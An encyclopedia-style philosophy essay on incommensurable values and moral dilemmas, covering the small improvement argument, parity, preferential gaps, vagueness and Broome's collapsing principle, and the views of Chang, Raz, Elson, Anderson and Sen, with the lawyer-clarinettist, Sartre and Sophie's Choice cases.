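# Incommensurable values and moral dilemmas: can an agent coherently decline to decide?

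## What it means to decline to rank, to choose or to judge

Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. A person faces a genuine moral dilemma when she ought to do each of two things but cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Incommensurability belongs mainly to the theory of value and rational choice, and dilemmas belong to the theory of obligation, but both raise the question of what a person should do, and what she may coherently think, when her reasons do not determine an answer.

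The problem matters outside philosophy because the standard formal theories of choice in economics and decision theory assume that an agent can rank any two options. People often report that they cannot rank two careers, two places to live or two conflicting duties. Either they have not thought hard enough, or the theories require something that rationality does not.

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans found that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side cannot be expressed in whole numbers. Ruth Chang notes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that the two lengths still share a scale, the real numbers, so they are not actually incommensurable. Aristotle later applied the word to values too different to be measured by a single unit, such as money.

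### Three cases

In 1986, the philosopher of law Joseph Raz described a person who must choose between successful careers as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents the case, neither career seems better than the other, and they do not seem equally good. Both are good lives, and nobody would reproach her for choosing either.

Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) told of a pupil who came to him for advice during the war. The young man's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, his father leaned towards collaboration, and his mother lived alone with him and for him. He could go to England to join the Free French Forces or stay and help his mother to live. Anything he did for her was sure to have an effect, while leaving might achieve nothing, because he could be stuck indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling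 in forms in an office in Algiers. But by leaving he would be acting for a whole nation rather than one person.

A hard case comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that one of her two children will live and the other will die, and that she must decide which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* stresses that if she chooses neither, both children will die. She therefore has a compelling reason to choose, but apparently equal reason to save each child.

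### Better, worse and equally good

Comparisons of value need a respect in which to compare. A stick is not greater than a billiard ball, full stop; it is greater in length, say, or in mass. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, argues that "better than" works the same way. Its full form is "X is better than Y with respect to V", and she calls V the covering consideration. One career may beat another on financial security while the two resist ranking on the sense of purpose they give. A claim that two things cannot be ranked is therefore incomplete until someone supplies the V. (If V does not apply at all, as when someone asks whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue, there is no hard comparison to make, only a muddled question.)

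Better, worse and equally good are *positive* relations because they describe how two things stand to one another, whereas "not better than" describes only how they do not. A ranking can therefore fail in two ways. In the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, and incomparable if no positive relation holds between them. If better, worse and equally good are the only positive relations, the two words apply to the same pairs. If there is a fourth, as Chang thinks (she calls it being "on a par"), some incommensurable options are comparable.

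Authors do not all follow this usage, and many apparent disagreements in this literature are about what "incommensurable" means. Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. Chang objects, and reserves "incommensurable" for things that no common unit can measure. Things without a common unit can still be ranked. For example, no unit measures both the value of a new car and the value of a gift to Oxfam, yet the gift may still be morally better. Chang counts six uses of "incommensurable", including Isaiah Berlin's, on which two values are incommensurable if they cannot both be fully realised in the world.

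So far the relations hold between the options themselves. Decision theory concerns what an agent makes of them, and writes X ≿ Y for "the agent holds X at least as good as Y". The axiom of completeness is then short:

For all X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.

If an agent weakly prefers X to Y (X ≿ Y) and Y to X (Y ≿ X), she is indifferent between them (X ~ Y). If only X ≿ Y holds, she prefers X (X ≻ Y). If neither holds, she has a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. An agent can have a gap without the options being incommensurable, and the reverse is also possible. She might have no view about two options even though one is in fact better, or she might simply like one of two incommensurable options more.

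### The small improvement argument

Why think that any two options are incommensurable, when they might just be equal? The main argument takes a pair that seems unrankable and improves one member slightly. Chang, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection on the subject, adapts Raz's example by raising the clarinettist's salary by ten dollars. With "as a career" understood throughout, the argument runs:

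1. The clarinettist's career is neither better nor worse than the lawyer's.
2. The clarinettist's career with ten dollars more is better than the clarinettist's career without it.
3. The clarinettist's career with ten dollars more is not better than the lawyer's.
4. So the two original careers stand in none of the three relations: neither is better, and they are not equally good.

The second premise is hard to deny, since the two careers it compares differ only in pay. The third rests on most people's judgement that an extra ten dollars would not settle the choice for someone who has weighed music against law for months and found neither better.

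Most of the dispute concerns the first premise. Donald Regan, a philosopher who thinks that one of the three standard relations always holds, objects that the examples always involve very different things, which are hard to compare correctly. In such cases, he argues, a careful person may conclude only that she does not know which career is better, not that neither is. Chang answers with a hiring committee that must compare a metaphysician and a moral philosopher for philosophical talent. Its members read everything the candidates have written, consult experts across the country, argue at length, and conclude that neither is more talented. She contends that this is a positive judgement based on evidence, not an admission of ignorance. Her example shows that people can reach the first premise by good methods, but not that they are right, and Chang claims only that the judgement has some warrant.

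Call the careers L and C, and the improved clarinettist's career C+. Suppose C and L are equally good. C+ is better than C, and C is at least as good as L, so C+ is at least as good as L. If L were also at least as good as C+, then C, being as good as L, would be at least as good as C+, which contradicts the second premise. So C+ would have to be better than L, which the third premise denies. C and L are therefore not equally good. The argument assumes at each step that "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A critic who gives up transitivity, which is a major concession, can accept all three premises and still claim that the careers are equally good.

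The argument also doesn't establish incomparability unless we assume that better, worse and equally good are the only ways two options can compare. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and points out that people on opposite sides of the debate take it for granted.

Versions of the argument about preference are older than those about value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at the idea in 1954. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, published a version in 1958 and credited it to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, and the philosopher Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. In the mid-1980s Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Raz each put forward a version about value. Parfit's version uses a literary prize instead of a career. A novelist and a poet compete, and neither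 is the worse candidate. A second poet, slightly better than the first, then enters, and it need not follow that the second poet is better than the novelist. Chang gave the argument its present name in 2002.

The improvement is small only to make the third premise easy to believe. The argument would work with any improvement that doesn't make the option better than its alternative, and a large one would be more striking. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* discusses a challenge to the original argument and then tries variations with large improvements. These variations point to cases in which an option combines a good feature with a bad one so that the option as a whole is not positive, negative or even roughly neutral.

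### A gap is not indifference

Someone who says "I can't choose between them" may be indifferent or may have a gap. We can tell which by adding a small sweetening, a change that makes one option slightly better. A shopper facing two identical tins of soup is indifferent, so a one-cent discount on one tin is reason enough to take it. In general, if X ~ Y, any sweetening of X makes it preferable to Y, for the reason given in the derivation about C and L. By contrast, the person choosing between law and music still can't choose if either the clarinettist or the lawyer earns ten dollars more. A small souring, which makes one option slightly worse, doesn't settle her choice either.

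The insensitivity has limits. Offer the clarinettist ten million dollars, or take away the instrument, and a preference may well appear. A gap is a region within which changes make no difference, and the region can be narrow or wide. Treating it as a kind of indifference, with the two options tied on some hidden scale, gets the agent's behaviour wrong from the first dollar. (Critics reply that the behaviour is itself the trouble, since a clever trader might exploit it in what is called a money pump.)

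### What "no right answer" can mean

People say of all three cases that there is no right answer, but they need not mean the same thing each time.

When they say this of the two careers, they usually mean that several options are permissible and none is best. Moral theories accommodate this easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dilemmas, if more than one act is right, the agent's obligation is to do any one of them. A donor who can afford a meaningful gift to only one of several worthy charities does not fail morally whichever she picks.

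In Sophie's case, they may mean that every option is wrong. She ought to save her son and she ought to save her daughter, so whatever she does, she will fail to do something she ought to do. Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist reject this description. They hold that Sophie has a single requirement, to save one child or the other, because that is the best she can do, and that she meets it whichever child she saves. If they are right, her choice, though horrific, has the same structure as the donor's. Moral theory therefore has to settle whether every option is wrong or several are permissible, because the facts of the case do not.

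Someone who declines to judge what Sartre's student should do may mean that there is no verdict to reach. The moral philosopher Thomas Hill uses the word "gaps" for places where a theory has no way, even in principle, of determining what an agent should do. These gaps are in a theory, whereas preferential gaps are in an agent. Sartre thought that the available moralities failed his student in roughly this way. Christian doctrine required him to love his neighbour, but did not settle whether that meant his mother or the patriot. Kant's ethics required him always to treat people as ends. If he stayed, he risked treating those fighting on his behalf as mere means, and if he went, he risked treating his mother that way. A theory with a gap gives no verdict on either course, so it differs from a theory that permits both, which counts each as acceptable.

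Ignorance can be mistaken for any of these. Some readers of Sartre hold that the student was unsure only about consequences. On their reading, the duty to enlist would have prevailed if he had known that he would make a difference against the Germans, and the duty to his mother would have prevailed if he had known that he would make almost none. The same encyclopedia entry makes the general point that not knowing which of two obligations prevails does not show that neither does.

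### Withholding a ranking, a choice or a verdict

An agent who faces such a case can hold back in three ways. She can withhold a ranking, which is a matter of attitude, by regarding neither option as at least as good as the other. She can withhold a choice, which is a matter of conduct, as Sophie would if she refused to name a child. Or she can withhold a verdict when someone else has to decide and asks for her opinion.

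The first does not bring the second with it. Suppose the person in Raz's example accepts an orchestra's offer on Monday because the offer expires on Tuesday. She has chosen, and she need not have come to think music the better career. An economist might reply that her choice reveals a preference, whatever she says about it. One choice cannot settle the point, but a pattern of choices could. Suppose she would willingly take law over music with an extra ten dollars, and would just as willingly, with no change of mind in between, take music over law with an extra ten dollars. If a complete and transitive ranking lay behind both choices, it would have to satisfy

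L ≿ C+ ≻ C ≿ L+ ≻ L,

and law would be better than itself. So no such ranking lies behind them, though she chooses every time and never stalls. Chang makes a related point about the judge of a piano competition, who must award the first prize even if the two finalists cannot be compared for musical talent. That the judge reaches a decision does not show that they were comparable all along, although Chang doubts that talent could then be what justifies it.

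An agent can also judge that he ought to do something without choosing to do it. Sartre's student might have become certain that he ought to enlist and still never have set out for Spain.

Sartre withheld a verdict when he told the student, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent." His reason was that no rule of general morality could show the young man what he ought to do. An adviser with a firm opinion might give the same reply because she thinks the decision belongs to the person who has to live with it, so an adviser's refusal to answer is poor evidence that she has no opinion. Sartre would not say which course to take, but he insisted that the student take one. He also doubted that asking for advice leaves a decision open. He remarked that a man who consults a priest of the Resistance has already decided what kind of advice he will get, and that the student, in coming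 to Sartre, knew what Sartre would tell him.

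## The view that a ranking always exists

Some philosophers think that two options always have a ranking, even when an agent declines to rank them. On their view, one of the three standard relations holds between the legal career and the musical one, so at least one premise of the small improvement argument is false. They then have to explain why so many careful people find all three premises convincing.

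### A ranking that nobody knows

The simplest explanation of the reactions described in the small improvement argument is ignorance. Suppose that each career has a definite overall value but the chooser can estimate the difference only roughly. For all she knows, law is worth up to $20,000 a year more than music, or up to $20,000 a year less, so she can't say that either is better. Adding ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary shifts the whole range by only ten dollars, so she still can't say which is better. Yet she is certain that the musical career is better with the raise than without it.

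Regan would say that her mistake is to infer that neither career is better from the fact that she doesn't know which is. If one of the original careers is better than the other, the first premise is false. If they are exactly equal, the third is false, because an extra ten dollars would make one better than the other. Similarly, someone who lifts two stones may be unable to tell which is heavier, even with a grain of sand stuck to one of them, but nobody would conclude that their weights can't be compared.

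According to Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's *The case for comparability* (2022), Regan's own case for a complete ranking rests on the requirements of practical reason and covers only "good" in the philosopher G. E. Moore's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Forrester (2022) for the more general possibility that options only appear incommensurable because of limits on what we can find out. With more knowledge, we might rank them and even measure how far apart they are, but that knowledge may be impossible to get in practice.

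Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), replies with cases in which the chooser seems to be the authority on how the options compare. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you right now. You add whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If the improvement is too small to notice reliably, you can add more cream and some cinnamon. The question is only how the desserts taste to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of. Chang makes the same point about pain, with a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache.

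The reply is good but not conclusive. Chang allows that even first-personal judgements have a margin of error, and she makes the improvement large enough to exceed it. But a person may be good at comparing pie with pie and much worse at comparing pie with sorbet. An improvement that is unmistakable in the first comparison could still fall within the margin of error in the second.

She also argues that choice requires practical certainty, not knowledge. You can be sure enough that you turned off the kitchen lights to carry on without checking, but you would need to be far surer that you hadn't left a baby in a parked car. She thinks you can likewise be sure enough that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equal. That certainty may entitle you to act on the judgement, but the judgement could still be false.

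A deeper difficulty is explaining exactly what the chooser doesn't know. Some ignorance is easy to understand, such as a clarinettist's inability to foresee whether her orchestra will go bankrupt. But suppose she knew all such facts, including what every day of both lives would be like. On this view, she would still not know the correct rate of exchange between the goods of one life and those of the other, a rate so exact that a difference of ten dollars could change the ranking. It is unclear what would make one such rate correct, or what evidence could reveal it.

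Parfit wrote that when two ordeals differ greatly in both length and intensity, there are no precise truths about which is worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that this imprecision comes neither from vague concepts nor from lack of knowledge, that we would still find it if we knew all the facts, and that it allows for options that are only imprecisely equal. Regan, by contrast, would expect someone who knew all the facts to know the ranking. Neither claim about this fully informed person settles the matter, because each assumes the theory it is supposed to support. Still, the view that we are only ignorant of the ranking requires an extra fact, and its defenders have the harder job of explaining what that fact consists in.

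### The argument from grammar

Dorr and colleagues do not try to say where the ranking comes from. They argue that words such as "more", "less" and "as" leave no room for its absence. Their thesis, which they call Comparability, applies to any expression F that comes in degrees:

If each of two things is at least as F as itself, then at least one of them is at least as F as the other.

The condition about being "as F as itself" excludes muddled comparisons, such as comparing the square root of two with something else in height, since the square root of two isn't as tall as anything, including itself. But it doesn't exclude comparing how good two careers are, because a career is surely at least as good as itself.

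The evidence for this view comes from inferences that speakers make automatically. They conclude that Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's when they hear that Taylor's isn't as good, and that Taylor's is at least as interesting as Kyle's when they hear that it is no less interesting. If the papers could be incommensurable, both conclusions could be false even when the premises were true. Speakers don't make the same inference with other relations. If my carburettor is not part of your computer, nobody infers that your computer is part of my carburettor.

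A defender of incommensurability might say that anyone who uses "as good as" assumes that the two items are comparable, just as anyone who mentions Ryan's Ferrari assumes that he has one. Dorr and colleagues test this by adding "might". Someone who says "Ryan's Ferrari might be in the garage" still assumes that he has a Ferrari. But someone who says "Taylor's paper might be as good as Kyle's" doesn't seem to assume anything about how the papers compare, and it would be bizarre to accuse them of doing so.

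Their other main argument starts from the principle that a good career is better than one that isn't good, which seems obvious whatever one thinks about Comparability. They call the general form of this principle Strong Monotonicity. The argument then uses a series of musical careers that differ only in salary, rising in ten-dollar steps from very poor to very rich. Anyone who accepts the small improvement argument for one pair of neighbours should accept it for every pair, with a suitably paid legal career as the third option each time. The series must contain neighbours C and C+ such that C+ is good and C is not. Let L be the legal career that is incommensurable with both.

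- If L is good, it is better than C.
- If L is not good, C+ is better than L.

Either way, L isn't incommensurable with both. So two neighbours can never differ in whether they are good, which leads to the absurd conclusion that either every career in the line is good or none is.

Anyone who replies that incommensurability stops exactly at that boundary would also have to accept a break at the boundaries of "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", because the same reasoning applies to each. Speakers can also move the boundary of "very good" more or less as they please, and a break would have to appear wherever they put it.

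The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Dorr and colleagues note that Johan Gustafsson does so for "good" because the principle conflicts with incomparability. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2024) also answers the arguments from the principle and defends the possibility of incomparable values. The dispute is then about whether to give up the judgement that good things are better than things that aren't good or the judgement that ten dollars would not settle the choice of career. Both are attractive, and neither is obviously safer to keep.

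The argument from grammar is also limited. It may show that "better overall" ranks every pair it applies to, but not that a person's reasons add up to anything "better overall" describes. Dorr and colleagues accept that English can express relations that leave things unranked. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* is more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, so neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. They reply that "more edifying and entertaining" combines two comparisons. That seems reasonable, but someone choosing a career might say that she, too, has several comparisons and no overall one to guide her.

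Dorr and colleagues explain why two careers can seem unranked even if there is always a ranking. They compare the judgement that neither career is better with the remark that a balding man is not bald, but also not not bald. Read literally, the remark is a contradiction, but people use it to mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Dorr and colleagues suggest that "neither career is better" similarly means that neither is *definitely* better, which is compatible with one of them being better.

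They also suspect that the small improvement argument proves too much. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that, if so, one more term of teaching would have put one of them ahead. But this objection has the same form as the argument about careers.

### Vagueness in "better"

A vague word has borderline cases. Some men are clearly bald, others are clearly not, and for some in between, counting their hairs wouldn't settle whether they are bald. On the most common account, it is neither true nor false that such a man is bald.

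Comparisons can also be borderline, though not everyone agrees. Silk, in *Comparative Vagueness*, notes that linguists often take "tall" to be vague but "taller than" to be precise, because "taller than" only orders things. That is plausible for height, which has a single dimension, but less so for baldness, which has several. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, imagines that Hank has fewer hairs, thin and scattered across his head, while Henry has more and thicker hairs in a ring around his scalp. There may be no fact about which of them is balder, because the meaning of "balder" does not settle exactly how to weigh number against thickness and spread.

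Elson thinks that "better" works the same way. His example is Katie, who lives in Sweden and is choosing between an exciting but expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper holiday on the beaches of Florida. Suppose that only price and adventure matter, and that a holiday's score is

S = αP + A,

where P is how well it does on price, A is how well it does on adventure, and α is the weight that price gets. To put in some numbers, let Florida have P = 80 and A = 30, and let Churchill have P = 20 and A = 63. If α is 0.5, Churchill wins by 73 to 70. If α is 0.6, Florida wins by 78 to 75. When it is vague where in that range the weight lies, it is vague which holiday is better.

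The model also reproduces the insensitivity to sweetening. The two holidays tie when α is 0.55. If Churchill becomes slightly cheaper, so that its price score rises to 21, the tie moves to about 0.56, which is still well inside the vague range. Exact equality would be rare, as it seems to be in life, because it requires a precise weight and precise scores that happen to balance.

For any exact value of α, one of the three standard relations holds. On one well-known theory of vagueness, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. So it is true that either Churchill is better, Florida is better, or they are equally good, although none of these three claims is true on its own. Elson says that incommensurability *is* vagueness, because he calls two options incommensurate whenever none of the three relations determinately holds. On his view, no options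 are incommensurate in the stricter sense, which requires all three relations to fail.

Elson's main argument is from economy. Evaluative words are already vague. If a king, a merchant and a pauper each give £5 a month to charity, the king is stingy and the pauper isn't, and if the merchant is borderline rich, he will be borderline stingy. Since this vagueness can produce the familiar pattern of judgements, Elson asks why we should posit a further phenomenon that does the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar argument to Henrik Andersson. Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) reaches the related conclusion that this argument cannot distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to vague comparatives.

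Chang objects that people treat the two kinds of case differently. Two players sorting a borderline-bald man into a "bald" or "not bald" pile could each toss a coin, and they would have nothing to argue about if they chose different piles. But if they had to decide whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, she says, a coin toss would be out of place and their disagreement would be real. In *Hard Choices* she adds that if it were merely indeterminate what to do, it would always be rational to decide arbitrarily, which would remove what makes such choices hard.

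Elson rightly answers that if both players agree that neither artist is determinately more creative, they can't also argue, on grounds of creativity alone, that Mozart belongs in the winner's pile. He says less about the discomfort most people would feel at choosing a career by coin toss, which he attributes to the stakes and to what coin tosses mean in our culture. His view is closer to Parfit's than it first appears, because on both views a fully informed Katie would still find no determinate ranking. They disagree about whether the indeterminacy comes from the word "better" or from value itself.

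Some philosophers hold that vagueness is ignorance too, and that an exact but unknowable number of hairs separates the bald from the rest. On this view, the vagueness view is a form of the ignorance view. Dorr and colleagues answer the worry about hidden exchange rates in the same way, by suggesting that a single correct weighting is no more incredible than a single cent that turns a career from not good into good.

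### The collapsing principle

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, proposed a stronger argument in 1997. If it works, vagueness is more than an alternative to incommensurability: the two cannot occur together. It rests on what he calls the collapsing principle, where "Fer than" stands for any comparative:

Take any two things, x and y. If "y is Fer than x" is false but "x is Fer than y" isn't false, then "x is Fer than y" is true.

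Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, presents the argument by comparing a philosophy job with a series of banking jobs that differ only in pay. The philosophy job is clearly better than the banking job that pays $10,000 a year and clearly worse than the one that pays $1 million.

1. Suppose that some banking jobs in between are incommensurable with the philosophy job. For each of these, it is false that the philosophy job is better, false that the banking job is better, and false that they are equally good.
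2. Suppose also that this zone has a vague upper edge. Then for some banking job B, it is indeterminate whether B is incommensurable with the philosophy job or better than it.
3. So it is not false that B is better than the philosophy job.
4. It is false that the philosophy job is better than B, because B pays more than a job in the zone, and the philosophy job isn't better than that one.
5. By the collapsing principle, it is true that B is better than the philosophy job.
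6. But then B's status is not indeterminate, which contradicts step 2.

A zone of incommensurability must therefore have a perfectly sharp edge, where one more dollar of pay changes a banking job from incommensurable with the philosophy job to clearly better. Broome finds that incredible and concludes that there is no such zone. He thinks there is only a range of pay in which it is vague which job is better. The principle allows this because, within that range, neither "the banking job is better" nor "the philosophy job is better" is false.

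The weak point is the principle itself, which Carlson (2004) calls dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*. His best-known case concerns two philosophers, Alf and Beth. They are equal in every quality that certainly counts towards being a good philosopher, but Alf has greater rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether that counts. It is false that Beth is better, but there seems to be no answer to whether Alf is better or the two are equal. Yet the principle implies that Alf is better.

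Broome replies that Carlson has assumed the kind of one-sided indeterminacy that is in question. Elson reports that Broome defends the principle on the basis that it would be wrong to hire Beth. Cristian Constantinescu suggests restricting the principle to comparisons in which it is clear what counts. But Elson gives a counterexample that meets this restriction, comparing three groups by how many tall men they contain. Group A has ten tall men, group B has ten tall men and one borderline-tall man, and group C has eleven tall men. It is false that A contains more tall men than B, and not false that B contains more than A, so the principle implies that B does contain more and the borderline man is tall. The same reasoning applied to B and C implies that he isn't tall. Denying that there are borderline cases would avoid the contradiction, but it would also give up the vagueness that Broome's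 argument needs.

Andersson defends the principle in *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* but concedes that, without a better argument for it, the debate seems to end in stalemate. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version meant to avoid the most common kind of counterexample. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, shows how to add vagueness to a formal model of value that already allows incommensurability, which casts doubt on the claim that the two are incompatible. The vagueness view can survive without the principle, as Elson's later argument shows, but it then rests on parsimony, which cannot establish that incommensurability is impossible.

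### What is left of declining

If the ignorance view is right, an agent who declines to rank is suspending judgement about a fact. That may be wise, but she should then treat the choice like any other under uncertainty, asking how likely each ranking is, how much she would lose by a mistake, and whether it is worth finding out more. Suppose she can assign probabilities to the possible rankings, and the two careers have exactly the same expected value. Ten dollars more for the clarinettist would then give music the higher expected value, even though she still wouldn't know which career is better. So ignorance can explain why a small sweetening doesn't change what she is willing to assert, but it hardly justifies ignoring the sweetening when she chooses.

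The argument from grammar applies to attitudes as well as options, because people use comparatives for both. If Comparability holds for "like", someone who likes both careers must like one at least as much as the other, which leaves little room for a preferential gap. In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues assume Comparability and draw conclusions about preference, credence and choice. They acknowledge that opponents may treat those conclusions as further reasons to reject it.

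On the vagueness view, what the agent ought to do may itself be indeterminate. Elson assumes that an option is permissible if and only if it is at least as good as every alternative. Katie must then go to Churchill if α is below 0.55 and to Florida if it is above; she may choose either only if it is exactly 0.55. Since almost every acceptable weight makes one of the holidays the wrong choice, her permission to pick can't come from the value of the holidays alone. It needs a separate rule for acting when it is indeterminate what one ought to do. Elson says that most writers allow an arbitrary choice in such cases, and that some require the chooser to randomise. More research into polar bears or air fares won't help Katie unless it changes the scores, because there is no fact about which acceptable weight is correct.

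## The view that some options cannot be ranked

Elson attributes Katie's trouble to the word "better", whose meaning doesn't settle how much price should count. Other philosophers attribute such trouble to the things being compared, because they hold that some goods differ so much in kind that they are incommensurable no matter how precisely we speak.

### Several values, and perhaps one ranking

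The most obvious argument for this view starts from value pluralism, which holds that there are several basic values that conflict and cannot be reduced to one another. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas who did most to make pluralism known, had in mind values such as liberty and equality. No society can have all it might want of both, and neither is valuable only as a means to some third thing, such as happiness, that could serve as a common measure. So when one law protects liberty and another promotes equality, it may seem that neither law is better.

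Pluralism leaves room for options that cannot be ranked, but it does not show that there are any. Chang points out that justice and mercy may share no unit, yet a state's policy of proportionate punishment does more for its legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Most pairs of values allow similar comparisons between a major example of one and a minor example of the other. Even if happiness and the pleasures of food and drink can't be ranked in the abstract, achieving a lifelong goal surely adds more to a life than a lukewarm cup of coffee.

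Unrankable options may not need pluralism either. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. If he was right, two pleasures might resist ranking even if pleasure were the only value, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Chang. (It is debatable whether Mill then still believed in a single value.)

The philosopher James Griffin argued that a sense of loss after choosing between very different goods is poor evidence that they are incommensurable, though pluralists sometimes cite it. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla may take two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still feel that she has missed something vanilla can't replace, even though she had no difficulty ranking the two.

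A more radical pluralist might follow Henry Sidgwick, who argued in 1874 that duty and self-interest rest on different basic principles. If there is no further value to which both contribute, then on Chang's account there is no basis for comparing them, and the question of which is better is as badly formed as the one about the number four and the colour blue. That is hard to accept, because someone who must choose between keeping a promise and saving her career isn't muddled. Chang would say that in any genuine choice, whatever matters applies to both options. But she then has to say what that is in this case, and a pluralist can reply that no such value exists.

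### Friendship and money

Raz offers a more specific argument, based on what certain goods require of the people who have them. Most people would refuse a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and would resent the suggestion that they might agree. Yet many people accept a well-paid job that takes them away for just as long, without feeling insulted by the offer. Raz explains the difference by what the two acts symbolise. Accepting money to give up a spouse's company treats that company as something for sale, while taking the job treats it as one part of a life that also includes work.

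Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs the rest of the argument as a process of elimination. The refusal expresses a high regard for companionship, so it must rest on some belief about how companionship and money compare. That belief can't be that money is better or that the two are equally good. Raz thinks it can't be that companionship is better either, because people would then be happy to buy friends, which they also refuse to do. They must therefore believe that the two can't be ranked. Raz also claims that only people with this belief are capable of having friends, though those who say that money matters more to them are not making a mistake.

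Chang finds it incredible that friendship should depend on believing that friendship and money cannot be compared. You don't stop being Eve's friend by judging that your friendship with her is worth more than a dollar. And if you had never considered whether friendship and money are comparable, your answer to a philosopher who asked could hardly determine whether all your past friendships were real.

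She also argues that the belief that friendship and money can't be ranked against each other is the wrong kind of belief to express respect for friendship, because it favours neither. Someone with no reverence for limericks may still think that a limerick can't be compared with lift music. We do express reverence when we call a pianist "incomparable", but we mean that the pianist is far better than the others, which is a ranking.

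The argument by elimination also has a gap. A person might think it best to avoid trading friendship for money at all, second best to have the friendship, and third best to have the money. She would refuse both to sell a friend and to buy one, yet still have a complete ranking. Raz concedes that such a ranking fits the behaviour but denies that it reflects what people think, since most of us don't regard those who give up friendship for money as acting against reason. Chang replies that they sometimes do act against reason, because someone who has all the necessities of life but no friends, and who could make friends as easily as money, should make friends.

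Her own explanation is that a good friendship is "emphatically" better than a sum of money, meaning that it is better than a million dollars and stays better however many dollars are added. This needn't be true of every friendship. Her counterexample is a forced, slightly uncomfortable acquaintance with the local butcher, which has some value but less than a million dollars' worth of goods.

Chang seems right that indignation is poor evidence that two goods cannot be ranked. If you could not rank Eve and the million, you would have to agree that swapping her for the million had not left you with something worse. Few friends would say that. Raz's example does show that people can refuse to trade two goods for reasons other than their ranking, so a refusal to trade doesn't show whether a ranking exists.

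### Comparisons that serve no purpose

Elizabeth Anderson, a moral and political philosopher, uses a pragmatic theory of value to argue that some goods are incommensurable. She holds that what makes something good is, roughly, that it is rational to value it, for example by loving, admiring or respecting it. She also holds that judgements comparing goods must have some practical use. If there is no good reason to compare the overall values of two goods, she argues, the judgement that one is better is neither true nor false, and the goods are incommensurable.

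Anderson thinks that we often have no good reason to compare options. Ranking every work of art by its aesthetic value would be foolish and boring. On a free Sunday afternoon, it makes sense to choose what to do on a whim. And if you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, you would ask what you owe to each of them, not which has more value. Anderson thinks that mothers and friends play such different roles in deliberation that comparing them directly is incoherent.

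Chang answers that a comparison that is pointless in the abstract may have a point in a particular choice. It is normally silly to ask whether a piece of doggerel has more aesthetic merit than some subway graffiti, but you have reason to ask if both are entries in a youth art competition that you are judging. If every comparison would be useful in some possible choice, no two goods are incommensurable by Anderson's test. You may also be free to choose a dessert on a whim and still have good reason to compare the desserts for nutrition.

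The case of the mother and the friend is harder to dismiss. Chang says Anderson has confused comparing two goods with measuring them on a common scale, or with trying to produce as much value as possible. This objection blocks the inference to incommensurability, but Anderson's description of how people deliberate may still be accurate. Someone who asks what she owes her mother can reach a decision without ranking the two.

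Even if Anderson's argument worked, it might establish something other than incommensurability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if comparative judgements about two goods have no truth value, it is neither true nor false that one is better. Incommensurability requires it to be false. Her position would then be closer to Elson's than to Raz's.

### Unfinished and finished gaps

These arguments are about goods, and an agent can have a preferential gap whether or not they succeed. The gap need not mean that she stopped thinking too early. The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls incompleteness *tentative* when an agent has not yet ranked a pair but might do so with more thought or information, and *assertive* when she holds that the pair can't be ranked. In her first week of deliberation, Raz's musician has a tentative gap. If she concludes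 after months that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good, her gap is assertive, and she may hold that conclusion as firmly as any preference.

A preferential gap can be tentative or assertive. An agent with a tentative gap has reason to seek advice or put off the decision, while an agent with an assertive gap can stop deliberating and choose.

Sen stresses that, either way, she may have to choose before she has finished judging. He therefore distinguishes two standards. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every alternative, and *maximal* if no alternative is better. When an agent can rank everything, the optimal and maximal options are the same. When she can't, there may be no optimal option, but a finite set of options still contains a maximal one, provided that her preferences don't run in a circle.

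In *Hard Choices* (1986), a different work from Chang's article of the same title, the philosopher Isaac Levi develops a theory of choice for agents who have not resolved conflicts among their values. He denies that an agent's decisions always reflect a single ranking of her values. He argues that people often have to act before they have balanced their values, and that an act can be rational without being optimal, as long as it is what he calls admissible. Levi's agent suspends judgement between value commitments somewhat as a historian suspends judgement between two accounts of a battle. She continues to use each commitment to evaluate her options, without rejecting either or settling on a compromise. Unlike the historian, who assumes that one account is true, she need not assume that there is one correct way to weigh her values.

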